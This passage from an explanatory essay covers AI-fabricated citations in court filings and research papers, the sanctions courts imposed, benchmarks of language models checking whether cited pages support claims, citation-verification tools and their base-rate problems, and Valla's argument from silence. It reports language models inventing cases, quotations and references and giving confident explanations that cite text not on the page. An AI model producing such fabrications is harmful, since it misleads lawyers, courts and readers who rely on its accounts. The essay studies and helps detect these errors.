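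A careful reading was enough to show that the opinions were invented. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and partway through becomes a claim by a passenger who missed a connecting flight. It relies on other cases that don't exist either, and Castel described its legal analysis as gibberish. Its volume and page number lead to an unrelated decision by a different court. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names ChatGPT had put on the opinions.

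### More than two thousand decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in 2025. He had collected 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore omits any fabricated citation that no judge noticed or thought worth mentioning. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

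The number of cases seems to have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The second-quarter figure matches the roughly five a day that Fortune reported in May. Charlotin had only 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter, about two a day, though that count will probably rise as more decisions reach him. He credits the decline mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

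Earlier in the year, others saw no decline. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem showed no sign of abating. In June, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) concluded in *Who Checks the Citations?* that it was still growing. Part of their evidence is a chart of the running total, which cannot go down. But they also ran an experiment that bears on Charlotin's explanation, giving the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive versions of the model behind free ChatGPT and checking more than 8,000 citations. The earliest versions invented about a quarter of their citations. A version from mid-2024 invented 1.2%, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.6%, so newer models have not always been better. However, the experiment does not include the models of 2026, which are the ones that would have to explain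 the decline.

Outside the United States the counts are much smaller. The barrister Matthew Lee's British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October. People can evidently pick up a fabricated citation without opening a chatbot. A senior crown prosecutor in England recently cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on an Irish political blog.

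A list of such cases also needs a support check. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, in which a lawyer's brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer could not explain them and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) pointed out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among 48 documented AI failures. The tracker's entry summarised the denial accurately but still listed generative AI as the system involved. Anyone who cited that entry as proof of an AI error would repeat the lawbook's mistake with Gelasius, because the judgment is real but does not establish that AI produced the false citations.

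### Real cases with invented quotations

A made-up case is fairly easy to expose, and lawyers now know to look for one. By February 2026, the Fifth Circuit had observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or statements of law (quoted in Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). With a false quote, the case exists and the citation gives the right volume and page, but the quoted words do not appear in the case.

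*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from Charlotin's collection. A court filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a well-known 2003 decision on who pays for producing electronic records, for the statement that a lawyer's duty to supervise "is nondelegable". The citation was correct, but the sentence was not in the opinion. The *Zubulake* decisions discuss that kind of principle, so a lawyer who half remembers them would have no reason to question the sentence. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025) reports another case, in which at least six of the decisions cited in a motion were about something else, and the judge dismissed the motion.

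Lori Will's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, is the clearest record of how such an error survives. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief that a lawyer had revised with an AI tool. Five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements.

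One of these was about *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a Delaware decision from 2002. Even the corrected brief cited it for the idea that people who manage a company on behalf of others nearly always have a financial stake in its success. Will read the decision, found no such idea in it, and noted that it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported the argument. *Perconti* is real, but it doesn't support the argument. The lawyer also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

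Removing the quotation marks makes the error harder to find. A reader can search an opinion for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it is missing, but has to read the opinion to discover that a paraphrase is wrong.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a commentary on the case, reports the outcome. Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI committee and was leading its test of the tool. He had left the checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The plaintiffs had already won the dispute over fees.

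Other corrections have gone worse. In *ai hallucinations*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group who replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more. Brinsa also reports on a federal government lawyer who blamed fabricated quotations on filing a draft by mistake. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had concealed his use of AI and misled the court.

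### Why law is a good place to check, and what still gets through

Court decisions are unusually easy to look up. A published American decision is cited by volume and page number, so anyone with access can check whether the citation leads to the named case. This is how Castel could tell that the citation for *Varghese* belonged to something else. The text is usually available too, and a lawyer often has to cite the exact page that supports the point. A historian checking Irving had to visit archives, and a scientist checking a reference may need a journal subscription and several hours to understand the paper.

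Lawsuits also give someone a motive to check citations. Opposing lawyers are paid by the hour to find weaknesses, and they gain if the judge stops trusting the other side. Avianca's lawyers flagged the problem in *Mata*, and the defendants did so in Delaware. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, dealt with a brief containing two nonexistent opinions and at least five nonexistent quotations from its own rulings. The opposing party, a Florida state agency, had found them, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). Even if the opponent doesn't respond, a judge can order the lawyer who signed the brief to produce the cases, whereas journal editors have no comparable power.

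Even so, somebody has to do the check. In a 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the opposing lawyers seem to have learned of the fabricated citations only when the court raised them. Verma notes that the court refused to award them any money because they had not reported the problem. The risk is greater if the opponent is also using AI. Amir (2026), in *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*, reported that a Mississippi judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

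Access is another weak point. Judicial opinions are in the public domain, but according to Liu and colleagues, the U.S. federal courts charge by the page and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener, the main free collection, is incomplete and often lacks the page numbers needed to check an exact reference. Canada has a single free database with nearly every decision since 2001, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search of it is enough to verify a case. Americans who represent themselves can't count on such a search. They are also the most likely to draft with a chatbot, and their share of fabrications has risen every year.

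Citations are also harder to check when they are numerous or obscure. In the ChatGPT experiment, older models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations each. For one of the newer models, the median was 105. A judge may know at once that a famous case does not support a claim, but is unlikely to know an obscure one. The newer models also put more citations into each document. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, even though it was written before chatbots.

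Finally, lawyers may trust specialised research tools too much. These tools retrieve real decisions before writing an answer, but a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), still found errors 17% to 33% of the time.

### What courts, arXiv and ACL do about it

American courts mostly rely on a rule that predates chatbots. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. Castel held in *Mata* that a fake opinion is not existing law, and Will quoted him in the Delaware order. The rule also covers a real case cited for an invented holding. Because the rule applies regardless of how the error arose, the Nebraska court could act without knowing whether AI was involved. The court struck the false citations and the arguments built on them, and referred the lawyer for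 possible discipline.

Some courts have added duties. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. Taken literally, this means checking that each authority exists and that the citation details are correct, but it is arguable whether a misdescribed case is "accurately cited". An order in an earlier Delaware case, summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray, requires the filer to identify the parts written with AI and confirm that a person has reviewed them, including the citations. Disclosure helps the judge see which parts to check, but it doesn't ensure that anyone opens the cited cases.

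Penalties vary, and a lawyer's behaviour after the errors are discovered seems to count for as much as the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations followed by evasive answers, according to Coale's (2026) *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*. The Eleventh Circuit's judges wrote that they were disappointed by a lawyer's lack of candour, made him pay the costs of exposing the errors, and referred him to a disciplinary committee. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions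 on two lawyers but not on a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

Judges tend to be gentler with people who have no lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 New York cases in a year, six of which involved people representing themselves, and found that courts were not imposing large fines on them.

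Academic publishing has no opposing party to check citations, so conference organisers have to do it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers it had accepted for 2026. These papers had passed peer review, and the organisers found the citations only when they checked the final versions. ACL responded by rejecting papers with hallucinated references without further review. Researchers who put such references in papers on arXiv, where many scientists post work before publication, now face a ban from the site.

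For a researcher, either penalty can be more serious than a $2,500 fine is for a lawyer at a large firm. But both are for citing works that don't exist. A paper that cites a real article for something the article never showed would probably go unpunished, whereas the Delaware lawyer did not. The narrower rule is easier for the organisers to enforce. A program can search for thousands of titles overnight, though with many false alarms, but checking whether an article supports a claim means reading it.

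### Software that reads the cited page

Language models might do some of that reading, but a support check requires giving the model the source itself. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) asks models to recover and verify legal citations from memory. Models often gave a specific wrong answer instead of declining to answer. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, was good at spotting wrong citations but poor at supplying the right ones.

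Verma gave models a paragraph from an American court opinion or brief, along with the text at the location it cited, and asked whether that text supported the paragraph. The test used roughly 2,750 citations. Verma assumed the original citations were sound and inserted errors into some copies. The easiest error replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, and a harder one used another case cited nearby. The hardest changed only the page number, as if a lawyer had cited page 112 for something on page 105.

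The table gives results for five of the fourteen model setups on citations from court opinions. In the last two columns, the instructions also told the model to check the page for any quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic.

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms | Wrong page caught, stricter instructions | False alarms, stricter instructions |
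|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

Every model detected unrelated cases almost every time, but none detected wrong pages nearly as often. The models did better on briefs, where they detected between 52% and 83% of wrong pages under the ordinary instructions. Verma suggests that mismatches are easier to see in briefs because briefs make narrower claims, but did not test this.

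The errors resemble those of a reader who opens the Acts of Sylvester, finds the sentence about priests and looks no further. In one example, a court had quoted an earlier decision about a Trump casino in Atlantic City for the principle that a company's statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, a page that describes competition between casinos. GPT-5 still accepted the citation, and its explanation cited a sentence about context that is not on that page. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined had explanations of this kind. A busy lawyer might well believe them, although they contain the kind of error the checker was supposed to catch.

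In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 failed to notice a wrong page and the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were nowhere on that page. A plain text search would have caught most of these errors, provided it allowed for brackets and omissions. Programs that check whether a source supports a claim should probably run this search first and reserve the language model for paraphrases.

False alarms matter because most citations in a typical brief are sound. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five give the wrong page. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning would flag about three of the five, along with about 12 of the 95 good ones. A lawyer who read only the flagged citations would have 15 to check instead of 100, but would miss two of the bad ones. The true rates may be somewhat better than those in the table. When three legal analysts judged a sample, they agreed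 with the test's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the pages labeled wrong may support the claim.

In practice, a program must also find the source itself. Liu and colleagues tested this with excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022, so that chatbots could not have written them. They inserted five kinds of error into half of the excerpts and added 300 case summaries written by language models, most of which were wrong. Their program gave a model up to 30 steps per excerpt to search legal databases and the web, open decisions, and look for words in them.

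With these tools GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, compared with 58% without them. It caught 95% of altered quotations, even though only a word or two had been changed, and 83% of false descriptions of a case. The result for quotations looks inconsistent with Verma's, probably because this program could search a decision for the exact words, and GPT-5 spent well over a third of its steps examining decisions it had already opened. It caught only 53% of wrong page numbers. A fifth of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so in those cases a human reader with the same free sources would have had the same problem.

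False alarms were again the weakness, as only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an inserted error. For Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding tool with access to the same free database, the figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors. A court clerk screening other people's briefs might still prefer Claude's results, since falsely accusing an honest lawyer does real harm. GPT-5's might suit a lawyer checking a draft, who can rule out a false alarm with a few minutes of reading.

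A few of the program's alarms correctly identified more than ten citation mistakes that the test had not planned for. The lawyers had made these mistakes in the original briefs, years before a chatbot could have caused them.

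## What it proves when a source cannot be found

When a search for a cited work turns up nothing, either the work does not exist or the search missed it. An *argument from silence* is the inference that something is false because records that should mention it do not. Valla made a long argument of this kind against the Donation before he examined its wording.

### Valla looks for the pope's governors and coins

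Valla asked what else would have happened if Constantine had given the West to Sylvester. The emperor would have presented the new ruler to the senate and toured the provinces with him, or sent envoys whose names someone would have recorded. He would have told his own officials to step down, because nobody counts as the lord of a city until new magistrates have replaced the old ones. Valla found no trace of any of this, and suggested sarcastically that it was all "done in the nighttime, and no one saw it at all". He knew of no governor Sylvester had appointed and no war he had fought.

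If the popes had once ruled the West, they must also have lost it, since they did not rule it in later centuries. Valla demanded to know who had driven them out, in what year, and from which city first, but again there was no record.

He then turned to Eutropius, who should have known of any such gift because he had lived under Constantine and his sons and marched with the emperor Julian against Persia. His short history of Rome, which appeared in the 360s, does not mention one. Eutropius also writes that Rome had never given up part of its empire before Julian's successor Jovian surrendered territory to the Persians. He could hardly have written that if Constantine had given away half of it a few decades earlier.

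Valla's last argument was about coins. He owned many gold coins of Constantine and later emperors, with Latin inscriptions. Whoever governed Rome issued coins, so popes who ruled the West should have left a great many. Valla had never seen a papal coin from the period, or heard of anyone who had. The first coins naming a pope date only from the eighth century, around the time of the forgery.

Some of this is weaker than Valla made it sound. He objected that no document records Sylvester accepting the gift, but very little paperwork survives from any fourth-century pope. He also claimed that historians knew every consul, tribune and aedile of Rome, but the names of most tribunes and aediles are lost. His case doesn't need that claim, because a pope who governed the western provinces would have had many officials, and it is extremely unlikely that all of them would have vanished from the record.

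### When silence counts as evidence

In *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set two conditions for concluding from a lack of records that an event did not happen. The event must be one that people would certainly have noticed and written down, and the records must have survived. Earthquakes and stranded whales fail the first condition, because they are much more common than the written record suggests. Much of ancient history fails the second, because manuscripts survived by chance.

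Langlois and Seignobos trusted the argument from silence most when an author meant to list everything of a certain kind and knew enough to do it. One of their examples is the *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register of offices that covers all the provinces of the empire, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. The register would have helped Valla's case against the Donation, because it dates from several decades after the supposed gift and shows the emperor's officials still governing Italy, Gaul, Spain and Britain.

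Even a striking silence can have an innocent cause. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog's failure to bark that it knew the horse thief. Duncan (2012) points out in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* that Holmes never rules out a sleeping or drugged dog, although someone had drugged the stable boy. Similarly, a badly written program for checking citations may record that a work was not found when the database refused the request because the program had sent too many.

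*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses probability theory to test the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. According to Duncan's summary, Stephens finds that the saying does not hold when somebody has actively looked for the evidence. If finding a record would make an event more likely, failing to find one must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly.

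How much a missing record lowers the probability of an event depends on how likely the record was to reach us. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains a method that splits this likelihood into three probabilities: that a writer noticed the event, recorded it, and that the record survived. Suppose a historian starts out undecided, at 50%, and gives each step a 90% chance if the event was real. The chance of a surviving record is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Finding none raises the historian's belief that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. With a 67% chance at each step, finding none raises it only to 59%.

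This calculation compares two probabilities. If the event never happened, silence is practically certain. If it did happen, silence has a 27% chance in the first example. Dividing one by the other gives a *likelihood ratio*, here about 3.7. For a citation, the ratio is:

likelihood ratio = P(no match | fabricated) ÷ P(no match | genuine)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a search finds no match if the citation is fabricated, divided by the probability that it finds no match if the citation is genuine. Multiplying the odds of fabrication before the search by this ratio gives the odds after the search fails. If the ratio is 1, the failed search is not evidence either way. The first probability is usually close to 1, so the ratio depends mostly on how often the search misses genuine works.

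When several kinds of evidence are independently missing, their likelihood ratios multiply, which is why Valla's case is strong. If the missing coins, histories and governors each had a ratio of 3.7, their combined ratio would be about 50. The absences are not fully independent, but coins and books survive in different ways, so a fire that destroys a library doesn't destroy coins in the ground.

An argument from silence gets weaker as it depends on more steps. Milstead's example is the Victorian writer Walter Cassels, who noticed that the church historian Eusebius never says that an earlier bishop, Papias, knew the gospels of Luke and John. Cassels concluded that Papias did not know them. His inference requires Papias to have noticed the gospels, written about them and had his work survive, and then requires the same three steps of Eusebius. If each of the six steps has a 60% chance, the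 silence barely moves a historian's estimate from 50%. A database search also depends on several steps, since the publisher must register an article, the database must collect the record, and the program must recognise it.

Duncan objects that nobody can measure such probabilities for a single ancient event, so the argument depends on an expert's judgement. That objection is fair for most historical uses but applies much less to citations, because anyone can search for thousands of references known to be genuine and count how many they fail to find.

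### How a program looks for a citation

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* describes a typical program for checking whether cited sources exist. The program was built for reference lists that came straight from a language model. For a published paper, software first has to extract the references from a PDF. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report that GROBID, a common extraction tool, sometimes extracted only about ten of a paper's 50 references.

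The program splits each reference into title, authors, year, DOI and venue, meaning the journal or conference. If there is a DOI, it looks it up in Crossref, a registry where academic publishers record their DOIs. It also searches for the title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, and takes up to five candidates from each. It then scores every candidate:

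score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part's score runs from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match, and a year off by one gets 0.5. The program labels a reference "existing" if its best candidate scores at least 0.85 and "fabricated" if the best score is below 0.60 or there is no candidate. Anything in between is "unresolved". Naser's audit, described earlier, used similar weights but only one threshold.

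The program can label both a careless citation and a fabricated one as unresolved. Suppose a student cites a real paper with the right title and journal, but names only half the authors and dates it a year early. The reference scores 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.825, which is unresolved. Now suppose a language model invents a title that scores 0.5 against a real paper's title, and adds that paper's authors, year and journal. This reference scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70, which is also unresolved.

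A program can also flag a genuine reference because of how it compares titles. Semantic Scholar lists a real 2024 paper as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", without the last three words, "language generation tasks". Another paper copied the short version into its references. Sakai and colleagues compare titles character by character and flag anything less than 90% similar. The short title is missing 26 of the full title's 86 characters, so the two are only about 70% similar and the reference is flagged.

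The program with the three labels compares words instead, and gives a perfect score when one title contains every word of the other. It would match the shortened title, but it would also give a perfect score to an invented title made up of a few common words from a real one.

### Five tools and 104 references

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on the reference lists of three academic documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and found problems in 33. The table shows how many references each tool flagged and the likelihood ratio calculated from those counts.

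| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 1.9 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it also flagged half of the genuine references. A flag from it therefore only roughly doubles the odds that a reference has a problem, which is weak evidence. HalRef flagged slightly more of the genuine references than of the problematic ones, so its flags did not help identify problems in this test. The test may have been unfair to HalRef, which its developer designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences.

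The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. "Problematic" also includes real works with the wrong authors, DOI or publication status, so the table cannot show how well the tools detect fabricated references in particular. Badalova and Mayr blame the errors on badly extracted references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases, and advise checking every flagged reference by hand.

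RefChecker is much better at confirming that references are genuine than at showing that they are fabricated. Of the 36 references it accepted, 35 were genuine. An editor could reasonably skip the references it accepts and check only the rest, although the rest made up two-thirds of this sample.

### When fabrications are rare

Nearly a third of the references in that test had something wrong with them. In most papers the proportion is far lower. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of 111 million references by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, estimated that 0.39% of references in new arXiv papers were fabricated in August 2025. The share of fabricated references among those being checked, called the *base rate*, strongly affects how likely a flagged reference is to be fabricated.

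Suppose RefChecker screens 100,000 arXiv references with the same error rates as in the test. About 390 are fabricated, and it flags 378 of them. It also flags about 50,500 of the 99,610 genuine references. Fewer than 1% of its flags are therefore correct, compared with 47% in the test, because the arXiv set has far more genuine references for each fabricated one.

The real result on arXiv would differ somewhat, because some of those 99,610 references would contain smaller mistakes, and a flag on one of them would be useful to its author. RefChecker might also raise fewer false alarms on papers that its databases cover well. But for half of its flags to be correct, even a tool that caught every fabrication could flag no more than about 0.4% of genuine references.

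Base rates also differ between fields. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.91% for SSRN, a collection of working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. At that rate, between 3% and 4% of RefChecker's flags would point to a fabrication. That is nearly five times the figure for arXiv, but still far too low for a flag to justify accusing anyone.

### A second search, and several flags in one paper

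Searching in the wrong place produces false alarms, so searching somewhere else should remove many of them. Suppose one search wrongly flags 5% of genuine works as missing and correctly flags 95% of fabrications. At arXiv's base rate, about 7% of its flags are correct. If a second search finds 95% of the genuine works that the first one missed, only 0.25% of genuine works are still flagged, and about 60% of the remaining flags are correct.

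That assumes the two searches fail independently, but they rarely do. An article in a small regional journal may be missing from both databases for the same reason. If the second search finds only half of what the first one missed, 13% of the remaining flags are correct.

Most of the failed matches in Zhao and colleagues' first search were not caused by fabrication. That search, in an index built from Semantic Scholar and the open catalogue OpenAlex, failed to match 4.9% of references. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which reduced the figure to 2.33%. Correcting badly extracted titles and searching again left 1.54%, which the researchers looked for in Google Scholar.

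*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches twice before it labels a reference fake. A language model first compares the reference with the results of an ordinary web search. If they don't match, the program searches Google Scholar, publishers' pages and DOI records, and a model compares the reference with those results. On references from real papers, the program caught 444 of 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine references. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 18, compared with 1.9 for RefChecker on a different and smaller test.

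In the same test, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the genuine references, almost half. Shi and colleagues noticed that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to. A model that answers from memory is making an argument from silence based only on what it retained from training, which includes little about most research papers.

GPT-5.2 did far better on the study's other test, where it flagged none of 3,586 genuine references. Those came from official bibliographic entries, without the odd abbreviations and missing details of real reference lists. GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both tests, but its false-alarm rate rose from 17% on the official entries to 47% on references from real lists. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the two tests as consistent. When choosing a checker, it helps to know what kind of genuine references its developers tested it on.

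At arXiv's base rate, even the two-stage program would flag about 5,500 out of 100,000 references, and only about 370 of those (7%) would be fabricated. People would still have to look up the flagged references, but there would be 5,500 of them instead of the 51,000 flagged by RefChecker.

Sakai and colleagues did this on a large scale, extracting about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or the ACL Anthology, the conferences' own archive. Both keep full lists of the papers they hold, so a missing title is stronger evidence there than in a general database. The program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers.

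The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. If they found a paper similar to the one cited, they called the reference fabricated only when at least two main details, such as the title and authors, didn't match. They confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, one in ten of those flagged. The chance of a real problem rose steeply with the number of flags.

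| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14.4% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 40.7% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 76.6% |

The same effect strengthened Valla's case. A misread character or an unusual title can leave a genuine reference unmatched, but that seldom happens four times in one paper. An author who copied one reference from a chatbot without checking it, however, has probably copied others.

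The researchers found no fabrication in 18 of the 77 papers with four or more flags. Flags in one paper can share a cause, such as a PDF that the software reads badly or a subject with many obscure sources. Checking only these 77 papers would also miss 236 of the 295 papers with a confirmed fabrication. Sakai and colleagues recommend a closer look at any paper with three or four flags, which is sensible for an organiser with little time, but an author checking a draft should look up every flagged reference.

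### References that stay unresolved

A program that must answer "real" or "fake" has to guess when the evidence is poor. An "unresolved" label lets it avoid guessing but is easy to misread as "probably fine". *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* reports a manual search for 35 unresolved references. The researchers found 4 of them and judged 16 to be fabricated. The other 15 remained unresolved even after searches of Google Scholar and DBLP, a catalogue of computer science papers.

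The program was much more reliable when it gave a definite answer. Of 32 references it labeled existing, 31 were real, and of 33 it labeled fabricated, 29 were fabricated. A reviewer can therefore use the label to decide where to spend time. The label also protects a writer who cites an obscure but genuine source from an accusation based on one failed search.

The label can also narrow an estimate, such as the earlier range of 16% to 62% for Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate. If 16 in 35 of Sonnet's unresolved references were fabricated, as in the hand-checked sample, the rate would be about 37%, with another 20% still unknown. This is only a rough guide, because the sample came from several models, not just Claude.

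### Two audits of the published literature

Estimating how many fabricated references a whole literature contains is easier in one respect than judging a single reference, because researchers can subtract the false alarms. Zhao and colleagues measured how often their search failed to match a title cited in papers from before chatbots. The rate stayed fairly steady until late 2022, so they treated it as the search's ordinary error and counted only the later excess as fabrications.

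By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated citations across the four collections in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample of recent papers.

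The estimate is reliable only if the search still misses genuine works at the same rate as before. If authors began citing more obscure material after 2022, or if the newest papers had not yet reached the databases, some of the extra unmatched references are to real works. Zhao and colleagues report that other versions of the analysis gave very similar results. They also found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use. AI is therefore the most likely cause of most of the increase, but the method cannot show whether any particular reference is fabricated.

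Topaz and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in an audit published in *The Lancet* and summarised by Badalova and Mayr. They started with 125.6 million references from biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number, an identifier from a major medical database. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title did not appear in the main scholarly databases. After further screening, partly by hand, they identified 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers.

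That is about one in 24,000 of the references they checked, or 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate about 65 times higher for PubMed Central, although both audits drew on the same archive.

Timing explains part of the gap. The *Lancet* figure is an average over three years, and fabrications became much more common during that time. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. If affected papers in 2025 averaged as many fabrications as those in the whole period, about 0.008% of the references checked that year were fabricated. The other audit's figure is still more than 30 times higher than that.

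Excluding references without identifiers probably explains much of the rest. This removed 28.5 million references, and fabrications are likely to be overrepresented among them because publishers often add identifiers by matching each reference against a database, and an invented reference has nothing to match. In Ansari's sample of fabrications from NeurIPS papers, only about a third carried an identifier belonging to another work.

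The two audits also treat doubtful cases differently. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if they had evidence against it, so their total omits any fabrication that one of their filters missed. Zhao and colleagues relied on a rise in the number of unmatched titles, which could include some genuine works. The *Lancet* method is better for an editor deciding whether to correct a paper. The larger estimate is probably closer to the total number of fabrications, because the smaller one leaves out so many of the references most likely to be fabricated.

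Neither audit shows who or what invented each reference. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research articles) as possible causes besides language models.

### Books, archives and small journals

The databases used for these checks best cover recent journal articles, conference papers and preprints, so failing to find an old book, a manuscript or an article in a small non-English journal proves much less. Zhao and colleagues list specialised publications and heavily mathematical papers as weak points of their search. They matched references by title, so they could do little with fields where references leave titles out.

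When Coleman was preparing the 1922 edition of Valla's treatise, a careful search had recently found no copy of Valla's works in the United States. Coleman based the text on a Vatican manuscript dated 1451, the only complete one he could find. A historian would cite it as Codex Vaticanus Latinus 5314. A citation-checking program would find no DOI or journal in that reference and might well flag the manuscript as fabricated.

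A general search can leave room for doubt, so the next step is to search a record that ought to contain the work. A journal's table of contents is the modern equivalent of the *Notitia dignitatum*, because the publisher means to list every article in the issue. When GPT-4.1 gave Niimi a reference to an invented paper on RFM analysis, it placed the paper in volume 12, issue 1 of a real journal. If the contents page for that issue does not list the paper, the reference is wrong. For a recent book, the publisher's list or the national library's catalogue can serve much the same purpose.

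Archives are harder to search conclusively because their catalogues often describe a whole box or folder of letters without listing each one, so a genuine letter can appear in no index. Nobody has a complete list of everything Victor Hugo wrote, so a failed search could not by itself prove that the letter ChatGPT gave Abbattista was invented. But a historian who cites a letter should be able to name the archive and folder that hold it, and an archivist can then look for it there.

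## Anachronisms and other contradictions of fact

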